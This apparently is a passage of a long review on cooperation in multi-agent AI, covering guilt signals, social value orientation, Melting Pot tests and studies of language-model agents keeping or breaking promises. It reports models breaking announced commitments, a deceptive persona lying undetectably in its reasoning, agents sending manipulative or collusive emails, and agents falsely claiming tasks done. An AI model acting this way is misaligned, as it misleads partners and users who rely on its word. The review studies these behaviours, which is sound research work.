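Selective agents in these models never misjudge a partner. But in his 1988 book *Passions within Reason*, the economist Robert Frank argued from the idea that people can recognize each other's dispositions only imperfectly. According to the summary in *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018), he held that moral emotions such as guilt evolved as honest signals of an intention to cooperate. If others can see that someone would feel bad about cheating them, they have a reason to cooperate with that person, even if they meet only once.

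A calculation with the standard payoffs shows how accurate recognition has to be. Suppose a share p of the population has the disposition and the rest always defect. Agents with the disposition judge each partner's type correctly with probability q, independently of each other, and cooperate only with partners they judge to have it.

When two agents with the disposition meet, both judge correctly with probability q² and earn 3 each. With probability q(1 − q), one agent wrongly defects while the other cooperates, and it earns 4. With the same probability, the roles are reversed and it earns 0. With probability (1 − q)², both wrongly defect and earn 1 each. Each agent therefore earns 1 + 2q on average. Against a defector, an agent with the disposition earns 1 if it judges correctly and 0 if it doesn't, or q on average. The defector earns 1 or 4 in these cases, or 4 − 3q on average, and it earns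 1 against another defector.

Weighting these payoffs by how often each meeting occurs, agents with the disposition do better than defectors when

p/(1 − p) > (1 − q)/(5q − 3),

which is possible only if q is above 0.6.

| Correct judgments (q) | Share with the disposition must exceed |
|---|---|
| 60% | no share is enough |
| 70% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 6.3% |
| 100% | 0% |

Guessing at random would give a q of 0.5, so agents have to do clearly better than chance. Even with a q of 0.8, a lone agent with the disposition in a large population of defectors earns 0.8 per meeting while the defectors earn 1, and the disposition can spread only after its share of the population passes one sixth. A developer, unlike evolution, can release many such agents at once, but would have to know that enough of their partners will be of the same kind.

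Wrongly rejecting a cooperator can be as harmful as trusting a defector. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a language model play the members of a hunter-gatherer band. Each run began with eight characters, two from each of four moral types: selfish, loyal to kin, reciprocal (helping only those who also help others) and universal (helping everybody). When the characters couldn't see each other's types, universal helpers survived in all four runs and reciprocal ones in two. The reciprocal characters sometimes mistook a cooperator for a selfish type and shunned it, while the universal ones never had to judge anybody.

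This result seems to count against selective cooperation, but it rests on very few runs. Reciprocal characters survived in only two of the eight baseline runs, where types were visible, so we can't conclude from these counts that hiding the types hurt them. The simulation was also harder on exploiters than a single prisoner's dilemma, where a defector profits before anyone finds out. Selfish characters tended to rob and fight, which exposed them quickly, and none survived in the runs with hidden types.

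### When the signs can be faked

Defectors gain from passing as guilt-prone, so they are likely to become harder to detect as they learn how. Suppose agents with the disposition still recognize each other 80% of the time but now detect defectors only 50% of the time. Their average payoff from meeting a defector falls from 0.8 to 0.5, while the defector's rises from 1.6 to 2.5. To do better than defectors, agents with the disposition must then make up more than five sixths of the population, up from one sixth. If defectors fool them more than about 53% of the time, no share is enough.

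Rosenstock and O’Connor study faking in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where players occasionally defect by accident. Their guilt-prone players stop cooperating with a partner that defects, but they apologize for their own lapses and forgive partners who apologize. Fakers always defect and always apologize, and each apology has some chance of convincing the other player.

A cost for apologizing can keep fakers out even if it is the same for everyone. A guilt-prone player incurs it once after a lapse and then returns to a long stretch of cooperation, while a faker incurs it again after each extra round of exploitation. The cost also reduces the benefit of guilt, so it is worth having only when fakers are very convincing. In simulations with games averaging 20 rounds and payoffs per round of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, guilt was most likely to spread at an apology cost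 of 0.4 when fake apologies worked 95% of the time, and at 0.2 when they worked 90% of the time. When they worked less often, any cost made guilt less likely to spread. Universal defection remained stable under all conditions, so guilt could persist once it was common but was not guaranteed to become common.

Frank's argument relies on signs of guilt that are hard to fake. Rosenstock and O'Connor point out that guilt, unlike some other emotions, has no fixed facial expression or posture, so even people can fake it to some extent, and a written apology is easier still to fake. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of copies of the same language model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had supposedly ended. Each copy could apologize, saw whether the other had apologized, and then chose its next action. Mistral Large 3 apologized after its partner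 had exploited it, but went on to defect even when its partner cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologized even after both sides had cooperated.

None of these models was trained specifically in guilt, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that were, but it does suggest that a partner can learn little from the words of an apology alone. An apology that requires a sacrifice should be more informative. In a further test, the models could add compensation to an apology by taking on part of the other side's penalty from the earlier round. After one side had defected on a cooperator, compensated apologies preceded mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for Claude or Mistral. However, the game ended after the choice that followed the apology, so compensation could not lead to the long stretch of cooperation that makes apologizing worthwhile for a sincere player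 in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model.

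## Social value orientation and tests with unfamiliar partners

In most of the experiments on inequity aversion and guilt, agents trained alongside others with the same preferences, but people's preferences vary more. Psychologists call the weight a person gives to others' earnings relative to their own "social value orientation", and they express it as an angle. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) built this angle into the reward of learning agents and trained agents with different angles together. They concluded that agents from mixed populations develop more general behavior, but they did not test these agents with partners from outside the training population. A year later, a DeepMind team that included two of the same researchers released a test suite for doing so.

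### An angle as a training reward

Suppose we plot an agent's own reward on the horizontal axis and the average reward of the other agents on the vertical axis. The angle of that point, the reward angle, describes how the group's reward is divided:

θ(R) = arctan(r̄<sub>−i</sub> / r<sub>i</sub>),

where r<sub>i</sub> is agent i's reward and r̄<sub>−i</sub> is the others' average. At 0° the agent has everything, at 45° it has as much as the others, and at 90° it has nothing. An agent's social value orientation, θ<sup>SVO</sup>, is the angle it prefers, and its training reward is

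U<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> − w × |θ<sup>SVO</sup> − θ(R)|,

where w sets how much a departure from that angle matters. McKee and colleagues call agents at 0° individualistic, at 45° prosocial and at 90° altruistic. The label for 0° is slightly misleading, since such an agent isn't indifferent to others but loses reward whenever they earn something.

With the standard payoffs and a w of 0.1 per degree, the training rewards are:

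| Outcome | Reward angle | Prosocial agent (45°) | Altruistic agent (90°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 45° | 3 | −1.5 |
| Agent defects on a cooperator | 0° | −0.5 | −5 |
| Agent cooperates with a defector | 90° | −4.5 | 0 |
| Both defect | 45° | 1 | −3.5 |

The prosocial agent does best by cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector, much like an inequity-averse agent. The altruistic agent cooperates with everybody, and the outcome it prefers most is being exploited. With this w, an agent with an orientation above 72.5° cooperates even with a partner that it knows will defect.

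### Uniform and mixed populations

The experiments used Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. Each population had 30 agents, and five of them, chosen at random, played in each episode. For each game, McKee and colleagues trained 12 uniform populations, four at each of 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, whose orientations followed a bell curve with a mean between 15° and 75° and a standard deviation between about 6° and 11°. A mixed population could still lean heavily toward one end of the range, since most agents in a population with a mean of 75° were well above 60°.

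The table shows a group's average total reward and, in brackets, how equally its members shared it (1 if all earned the same, 0 if one agent earned everything).

| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 (0.91) | 319 (0.64) |
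| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Groups made up entirely of altruists earned a lot, but a few members collected nearly all of the reward while the rest did the work. The reward formula may explain this, because the agents all want to earn less than the others, and they can't all do so. The penalty for missing the preferred angle can never exceed 90w, so an agent that eats enough apples still gains overall.

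In the mixed populations, orientation also predicted behavior. McKee and colleagues examined one successful population per game, each with a mean orientation of 75°. Agents with higher angles ate the last apple in a patch less often, kept farther away from others while harvesting, and cleaned more. They also tended to leave for the river while apples were still in view.

### What the claim of generality rests on

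The argument that mixed populations learn more general policies rests on the median agent's reward. An agent that always cleans, whoever else is in the group, has specialized, and a population of specialists in which only a few members earn high rewards has a low median. In HarvestPatch, the median at the end of training was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the medians were 14.4 and 4.2, respectively. Both differences were statistically significant.

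But these scores come from games among agents that had trained together, so they aren't evidence of how the agents would play with strangers. They do show that more members of a mixed population earn something, which is a reasonable sign of flexibility because the groups kept changing.

The comparison also confounds variety with the average orientation. Mixed populations did best at a mean of 75°, but there was no uniform population at that angle, so we don't know whether one would have done just as well. At 45°, where both kinds exist, the mixed populations earned slightly more in HarvestPatch, and both kinds failed in Cleanup. Comparing mixed populations with wider and narrower spreads is a more direct check. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread went with a slightly higher median when the mean orientation was high. McKee and colleagues found no significant effect of spread in Cleanup.

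### Melting Pot

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, argued that research on groups of learning agents lacked tests on material outside the training set, which are standard elsewhere in machine learning. Writing new test games takes a lot of work, but changing the other players turns a familiar game into a new problem. Melting Pot therefore provides 21 games and more than 80 test scenarios, each of which combines a game with a "background population" of existing players. Researchers can train their agents in a game for as long as they like, but the agents don't meet the background players during training and can't learn during the test. The suite therefore tests how agents behave with new partners in games they already know.

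Melting Pot's designers trained the background players with reinforcement learning, mostly using special rewards that produce a particular habit. For more complex habits, they wrote simple rules that switch between learned behaviors. For example, one player in Clean Up (Melting Pot's version of Cleanup) cleans only while others are cleaning.

In "resident" mode, the tested agents are in the majority, and the scenario usually tests whether their way of cooperating still works when a few strangers are present. In "visitor" mode, they are in the minority, and the scenario often tests whether they can notice and follow the strangers' habits. Another type of scenario fills every place with copies of one agent, which reveals agents that do well only if others do the cleaning.

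An agent population's raw score is the average reward of the tested agents, excluding the background players. To compare scores across games, Leibo and colleagues rescale them so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best an "exploiter" that trained directly on the test scenario to maximize its own reward.

### Agents trained on shared reward meet strangers

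Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a prosocial version that maximized the whole group's average reward. (Others have since trained language models on summed rewards.) On average over all scenarios, the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones. The raw scores below, averaged over the three algorithms, show how much this depends on the game and on the company:

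| Game | Strangers among the players | Selfish | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | none | 0 | 99 |
| Clean Up | 3 of 7, who never clean | 0 | 17 |
| Commons Harvest | none | 16 | 60 |
| Commons Harvest | 2 of 16, who overharvest | 16 | 22 |
| Commons Harvest | 6 of 16, who overharvest | 16 | 10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | none | 7 | 20 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 of 8, who cooperate | 11 | 13 |
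| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 of 8, who defect | 7 | 6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7 of 8, who cooperate | 27 | 6 |

In Clean Up, three free-riders reduced the prosocial agents' reward by more than four fifths, but the prosocial agents still did better than selfish agents, which never got the river clean. Even the exploiters, which had trained against these same free-riders, earned nothing. Training on shared reward therefore helped in this game, even though it let others take advantage. In Commons Harvest, it helped when there were two greedy strangers but hurt when there were six, who also often fired a beam at other players.

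The prisoner's dilemma used the standard payoffs. Eight players walked around collecting tokens for cooperation or defection, then challenged one another, and each player's mix of tokens determined how much it cooperated. Two defectors cut the prosocial agents' average from 20 to 6. Two strangers who cooperated also lowered it, to 13, so about half of the loss seems to come from playing with unfamiliar partners rather than from defection.

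Even more surprisingly, the lone prosocial visitor among seven cooperators scored only 6, although its partners almost never defect. The rules may partly explain this. After an encounter, the player with the lower payoff has to leave for 200 of the game's 1,000 steps, and in a tie the challenger stays. A defector among cooperators wins its encounters and keeps playing, while a cooperator that is slow to issue challenges spends much of the game waiting.

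Leibo and colleagues say prosocial agents scored low in Stag Hunt tests because they had learned only to cooperate in training, so defectors could exploit them. A lone prosocial agent among strangers who hunted hare averaged 4, compared with 25 for a selfish one. When strangers made up at least half the group, they earned more on average alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but they now did best in the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt, as well as in Clean Up and two versions of Commons Harvest. Both the scenarios and the training setup had changed, so the reversal has no single obvious cause. Still, shared reward did not make the poor 2021 results in the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt inevitable.

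Agapiou and colleagues also warn that the rescaled scores can mislead. In the Clean Up scenario with free-riders, the exploiter again did no better than random play, which sets the top of the scale far too low and inflates other agents' scores. In a game called Coins, random play does so badly that every trained agent seems successful, although none had learned to cooperate.

### Training against partners of varied orientation

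A designer can also use agents with different orientations as practice partners for another agent. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) trained four agents with orientations of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, stopped their learning, and then trained a selfish agent against them. The idea is that an agent trained with many kinds of partner is less likely to find a new partner's behaviour unfamiliar.

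They used a different formula for orientation, in which an agent maximizes

r<sub>i</sub> cos θ + r̄<sub>−i</sub> sin θ.

At 0° this agent really is selfish, and at 45° it values others' reward as much as its own. The two formulas can lead to opposite behavior at the same angle. With the standard payoffs, an agent with the second reward cooperates with both cooperators and defectors if its angle is above about 18°, and otherwise defects against both. At 45° it would therefore let a defector exploit it, but McKee and colleagues' 45° agent would not.

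The tests came from Melting Pot 2.0. In the two-player games, the selfish learner met ten kinds of partner, including some that always cooperated or always defected and six that reciprocated or retaliated. These are its average rescaled scores, next to those of a learner that practiced against selfish agents and of selfish agents that had simply trained together:

| Game | Practiced against varied orientations | Practiced against selfish agents | Selfish agents trained together |
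|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Externality Mushrooms (five players) | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

The learner outscored both alternatives only in the Stag Hunt, and the gain is small given that it is an average of three training runs. Its behavior there is better evidence than its score. It tended to hunt stag with partners that hunted stag and hare with those that didn't, while a learner trained only with selfish agents always hunted hare. The learner also adapted to its partners in Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Its score suffered because many test partners usually defected, and it responded less accurately to partners that sometimes cooperated.

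In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner defected on everyone. Madhushani and colleagues explain that its practice partners either always cooperated or always defected, and defection is the best response to both. The partners' behavior follows from the reward formula. In this version of the game, defecting on a cooperator earned a reward of 5, so an agent should always defect if its angle is below 14° and always cooperate if it is above 34°. All four practice partners had angles below 14° or above 34°. They varied in how much they cared about others, but none would reward the learner's cooperation or punish its defection. This variety did not prepare the learner for test partners who did respond to its behavior, and it did badly against them.

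### Two contests

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the results of a Melting Pot contest in which 23 teams submitted agents for 51 held-out scenarios. The organizers had labeled each scenario with the social abilities it called for, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues used the scores to estimate each entry's chance of success in scenarios that called for a given ability and in those that didn't.

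Entries with high overall scores stood out mainly in the second respect, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocating and following conventions. The winning team had used hand-written rules tailored to particular games, so a high score on held-out partners doesn't require a cooperative disposition, or even learning. The estimates of individual abilities are rough, because few scenarios called for some of them and Tešić and colleagues kept only the seven labels that were associated with lower scores, one of which was visitor mode.

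The Concordia contest, held in 2024, ran the same kind of test in language. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe agents from 25 teams, all running on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The teams could add memory, calculations and instructions around the model but could not retrain it. In 14 held-out scenarios with unfamiliar partners, the agents haggled over fruit, decided whether to join a strike, and negotiated an alliance between two villages.

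The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational" baseline agent. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior. Several participants had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests they had tuned their agents to those. The same problem appeared in Melting Pot with agents trained from scratch. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so the absolute scores are weak evidence about current models.

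### Telling a language model its orientation

A language model can act out an orientation described in its prompt, without a new reward. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), model players with low angles proposed trades that asked for more than they offered far more often than players with high angles did. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment in a sequential social dilemma* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) compared such behavior directly with people's choices.

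They used the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or pass. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn for up to six turns. Whoever ends the game takes 75% of the pot. If nobody ends it, both players get nothing in one version and split the pot equally in the other. A selfish player who expects the partner to be selfish too ends the game at once, although both would earn more if it ended a few turns later.

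Saponara and colleagues had data from 326 people who had played one version or the other and had completed a measure of social value orientation, which consists of six choices between ways of dividing points with a stranger. For each of the 56 patterns of answers these people gave, the researchers showed a model the answers, the resulting angle and its label, and told it either to act accordingly or to predict what such a person would do. They then weighted the model's decisions by how common each pattern was.

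Across eight models, this brought the probability of ending the game closer to people's, reducing the average gap by 25% in the version that ends with nothing and by 36% in the version that ends with an equal split. Higher angles generally made the models more willing to pass. The fit often remained poor. In the first version, a player that decided by coin toss came closer to human behavior than six of the eight models, probably because people's choices varied while the models tended to make the same choice nearly every time. GPT-5.4 Mini had the best fit in the other version, even though it usually failed a test of its understanding of the rules.

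The models in this experiment were following a description, not a disposition acquired through training. They also didn't play against a partner. The prompt supplied the earlier moves, so the results don't show how a model told to be prosocial would do against a partner that ends the game whenever it can.

Saponara and colleagues also gave the six questions to the models without assigning them an orientation, and the answers changed with the wording. GPT-5.4 scored as self-interested when asked what it preferred and as prosocial when asked what a participant would prefer. Listing the same options in reverse order lowered the average angle of Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 Nano but raised that of GPT-5.4. On average, the measured angles had no detectable relationship with how the models played by default, so a developer couldn't use this questionnaire to check whether training had made a model more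 prosocial.

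## How often language models keep their announced actions

A designer would want to know how often a language model already does what it announces before adding a consistency reward to its training. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* measured this for nine models in six one-round games with groups of three to five players. Each model's prompt included its own announcement and those of the other players, and the model then chose its action privately. On average, models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, but many of these departures would have hurt nobody.

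### Who gains from a broken announcement

The study compares the outcome of each deviation with what would have happened if everyone had acted as announced. A deviation is "win-win" if the agent gains and the group does not lose, "selfish" if the agent gains at the group's expense, "altruistic" if only the group gains, and "sabotaging" if neither does.

In the fishing game, three players can each catch up to five fish. If they take more than nine in total, the lake collapses and they all get nothing. Suppose the model has announced a catch of 2 and the others have announced 4 each. If all three keep to this, they take 10 and the lake collapses. If the model catches 1 instead, it saves the lake and still gets a fish, which is win-win. Catching none is altruistic, because it saves the lake but leaves the model with nothing. A consistency reward that penalized every mismatch between announcement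 and action would discourage both choices and favor the announced catch of 2, which leaves all three players with nothing.

However, the win-win label assumes that the other players stick to their announcements. If all three have announced a catch of 1, any one of them can take 5 without harming the lake. If all three take 5, the total is 15 and they all get nothing.

Models made a win-win deviation 72.9% of the time when one was available. The rate was 38.4% for selfish deviations, 27.7% for altruistic ones and 19.3% for sabotaging ones.

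### How much weight the announcement carried

The overall deviation rate of 56.6% is only about 10 percentage points below the 66.7% average expected from a model that ignored its announcements completely. Because every possible announcement came up equally often, such a model would still match its own by chance half the time in the three games with two options and one time in six in the three games with six options. GPT-5-mini's deviation rate was exactly 66.7%.

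The table also shows results for a public goods game, in which players keep their tokens or put them into a pool that pays out 1.5 times its contents in equal shares. In this game, every profitable deviation is selfish. The last column gives the share of deviating answers whose reasoning never mentioned the announcement.

| Model | Deviations, all games | Deviations, public goods | Announcement not mentioned |
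|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 83% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 37% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 46% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 83% | 19% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 50% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54% | 29% | 47% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 0% | 59% |
| *A model that ignores its announcement* | *67%* | *83%* | |

Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the reasoning behind 20,428 answers that deviated from the announced action. Half never mentioned the announcement, and another 4% mentioned it without noting that the action differed. Only 16% explicitly mentioned breaking a promise or reasoned strategically about doing so. The rest used neutral phrases such as "reconsidering". Most deviating answers therefore expressed no awareness of the deviation, but this was true of only four of the nine models individually.

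The paper concludes that models mostly pursue payoffs without reflecting on the promise. But the models were prompted for only brief reasoning, so not mentioning the promise is weak evidence that they didn't consider it. The written reasons can also be unreliable. In one published example, Qwen3-30B explains why it will keep its promise to catch no fish, but its recorded catch is 5.

### Whether an assigned announcement is a promise

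The study's main limitation is that the researchers assigned the announcements instead of letting the models choose them. Assigning them gave every model the same incentives to deviate, and the paper argues that a model that breaks an assigned commitment would probably also break one it chose itself.

That does not hold for people. In Vanberg's experiment, deciders were less likely to roll for someone who had received a promise from somebody else than for someone they had made a promise to. A player who is given an announcement has not committed to anything, and may have good reason to revise it, as in the fishing example. However, a language model's only record of its earlier announcements is the text in its prompt, and this prompt contained the words "You publicly announced". The other players would have the same reason to rely on the announcement whoever wrote it.

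The study is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model gives any weight to a commitment on record, but it cannot show whether a model makes promises it doesn't intend to keep. The prompt also told models to maximize their payout, which made deviating from the commitment the natural choice.

Models can behave very differently when they write their own pledges. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five play 20 rounds of a public goods game. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed all their tokens once they could talk publicly. Qwen Plus broke 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises, about ten times the next-highest rate among the six models. These games were repeated, which may explain part of the difference.

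Seyedin and colleagues also added a manager who could fine or reward players for their actions. With the manager, Qwen went from never contributing to contributing in 56% to 76% of cases, but 13% to 33% of its promises were still false.

### Separating the plan from the announcement

Several of the same researchers then let models write their own announcements in repeated games. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five played ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. These are the rates at which actions differed from announcements when all five agents were copies of one model:

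| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dinner bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| Public goods | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Fishing | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteering (one must pay or all lose) | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Crowded bar (fun only if under half go) | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Joint project (lowest effort sets the reward) | 15% | 0% | 25% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude always kept its word on the joint project but usually broke it when someone had to volunteer. Averaged over all these groups, about four fifths of the deviations followed a private plan that already differed from the announcement. The procedure may have encouraged this, because the agent had to state separately in its plan what it would do and what it would say, and it saw that plan again before acting.

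Agents that break their announcements equally often can also behave in opposite ways. In the dinner game, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2. Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99. A consistency reward would penalize both equally, and Llama could avoid the penalty by ordering the expensive dish it had announced.

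Models can also become more honest without cooperating. Claude's groups broke every announcement in the first round of the dinner game but only 6% in the second. They still earned 2 each, because they now announced the expensive dish and ordered it. In the public goods game, both Claude and GPT-5.2 became much more honest over the ten rounds. Claude's earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07, where 7.50 is the most each player can earn if everyone contributes everything. GPT-5.2 ended at 5.03, almost exactly what a group of free riders earns.

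The fishing game suggests that individually harmless deviations can cause serious harm together. In the first round, Claude agents departed from 95% of their announcements and earned nothing, presumably because most of them raised their catches at the same time.

### Payoff gaps between models

Shi and colleagues also placed a single Llama agent among four agents of another model in the dinner game. Among GPT-5.2 agents, Llama averaged 0.82 per round and the others 2.37. Among Claude agents, Llama averaged 0.02 and the others 2.62. Both gaps appeared in the first round and persisted. GPT-5.2 and Claude had no such gap when they played each other, since both always ordered the expensive dish.

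According to the paper, Llama treats announcements as binding and orders the cheap dish when others say they will, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. The payoffs suggest that Llama only partly trusted the announcements. Because all diners pay the same share, two diners' payoffs differ by 5 when they order different dishes and are otherwise equal. The average payoffs therefore imply that GPT-5.2 and Claude ordered the expensive dish practically every time, while Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude.

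Llama agents playing among themselves also ordered a cheaper dish after announcing the expensive one, which an agent that believed announcements wouldn't do. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the reported gap was 2.85 in Llama's favor. The gaps show that models can fare very differently in the same group, but the cause is less certain.

### How much a message reveals

A message can also be judged by how well it predicts what its sender does next. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, except for a payoff of 5 for defecting on a cooperator. One action in ten was flipped at random. The paper calculates how much a message reduced uncertainty about the sender's next action, given the sender's previous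 action. The maximum reduction is 1 bit when the two possible actions are equally likely.

| Persona in the prompt | Information in messages | Promises to cooperate broken |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 0.50 bits | 0% |
| Neutral | 0.49 bits | 1.1% |
| Deceptive | 0.02 bits | 84% |

Like "speaker consistency" in *Social Influence*, this measure would make a poor reward because a reliable liar could score as highly as an honest agent. An agent that always cooperated and always said so would score zero, because its action never varied. The deceptive persona's low score is partly due to the same effect, since it defected nearly all the time.

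The deceptive persona's private reasoning gave no sign of which promises it would break. A classifier that read the network's activations separated kept from broken promises perfectly, although only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere. Even so, the result is another reason not to assume that a deviation leaves no trace in a model's activations just because the model doesn't mention it.

Messages also increased the reward from exploitation. Tirapongprasert and colleagues put one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones in a simplified version of Cleanup. The deceptive agent's average reward per round rose from 3.76 without messages to 7.13 with them, while each benevolent agent's fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceptive agent had pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested.

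Even an agent that keeps its promises can send dishonest messages. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails between models running competing vending businesses for a simulated year. They classified 12.6% of the emails as containing false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats, but the agents often made the transfers they promised in those emails. A consistency reward would not penalize such an email if the agent kept the promise in it.

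### Promises that an agent cannot keep

Agents sometimes promise things they have no way of doing. For example, a chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may not run again until the user writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as the term for promises of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or setup can carry out. The agent may lack the necessary tool, may not be running at the promised time, or may have promised something on behalf of a person it cannot direct.

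The researchers tested four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on 293 requests, such as reminders and callbacks. When the models had no tools and no information about their setup, 45.9% of their replies either made an empty promise or falsely claimed that the task was done. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, though it also judged the replies. Tang and colleagues then tried three remedies on the open models. The table gives changes in percentage points:

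| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Needless refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State what the agent can do | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Tell it to use a tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check replies and rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting worked best, but it only removed the false promise. It did not schedule the reminder.

### Who may release an agent from a promise

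Keeping a promise can be a mistake if the person who received it no longer wants it kept. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an office assistant makes Alice a promise, such as to book a room once an agenda is final, and someone then cancels the request. Only Alice, a person she names, or somebody authorized by the assistant's operator can release it from the promise, so outranking Alice is not enough.

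Smaller models often carried out a promise after being validly released from it. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 69% of runs in which Alice herself had cancelled, typically after acknowledging the cancellation. Larger models tended to drop a promise no matter who cancelled it. When a colleague without authority cancelled, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. Some of these failures were due to forgetting, since Qwen3.8-27B also dropped 31% of promises that nobody had cancelled.

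A written policy on who may cancel largely corrected the larger models' deference, but not the smaller models' habit of overriding Alice. A ledger in which the agent recorded each promise and its status did more to correct the overriding than the deference. It reduced Qwen3.5-9B's rate of carrying out released promises from 67% to 6%, but without the policy, models recorded 42% to 85% of invalid cancellations as releases. With both the policy and the ledger, GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of cases correctly, up from 49% with the policy alone.

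### What a consistency reward should count

A reward that only compared messages with actions would penalize an assistant for respecting Alice's cancellation. The reward also needs a record of who received each promise and whether that person has released the agent from it. Exempting deviations that seem harmless would be riskier, because agents might all make the same exception at once, as in the fishing game. If a release were required, the fisher in the worked example would have to ask the others before changing its catch.

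When an agent makes a promise it cannot keep, the penalty should apply to the reply containing the promise, because making it was the mistake. Needless refusals should also be penalized, or the agent could learn that promising nothing is safest.

The size of the penalty must also suit the game. In the dinner game, switching from the cheap dish to the expensive one always raises a diner's payoff by 3.8, so k would have to exceed 3.8, whereas with the standard payoffs it has to exceed 1. Even then, an agent could avoid the penalty by announcing the expensive dish, as Claude learned to do without any such reward. A designer should therefore track how often an agent promises to cooperate as well as how often it keeps its promises.

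Even successful training could lower Llama's payoff if its partners lacked the same training. If training led Llama to promise the cheap dish and order it every time, while four partners always ordered the expensive one, Llama would earn −1.8 per round and each partner 3.2. The gap would grow to 5, nearly twice the gap with Claude.

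## Moral rewards in language models fine-tuned on the prisoner's dilemma

An agent rewarded for consistency can still announce a selfish plan and carry it out. Moral fine-tuning rewards or penalizes the action itself, regardless of what the agent announced. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied this method to Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model from Google. They trained it only on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and then tested it in four other games. Other researchers have since applied moral rewards to written dilemmas, or trained a model on worked examples instead of rewards.

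### A prisoner's dilemma in disguise

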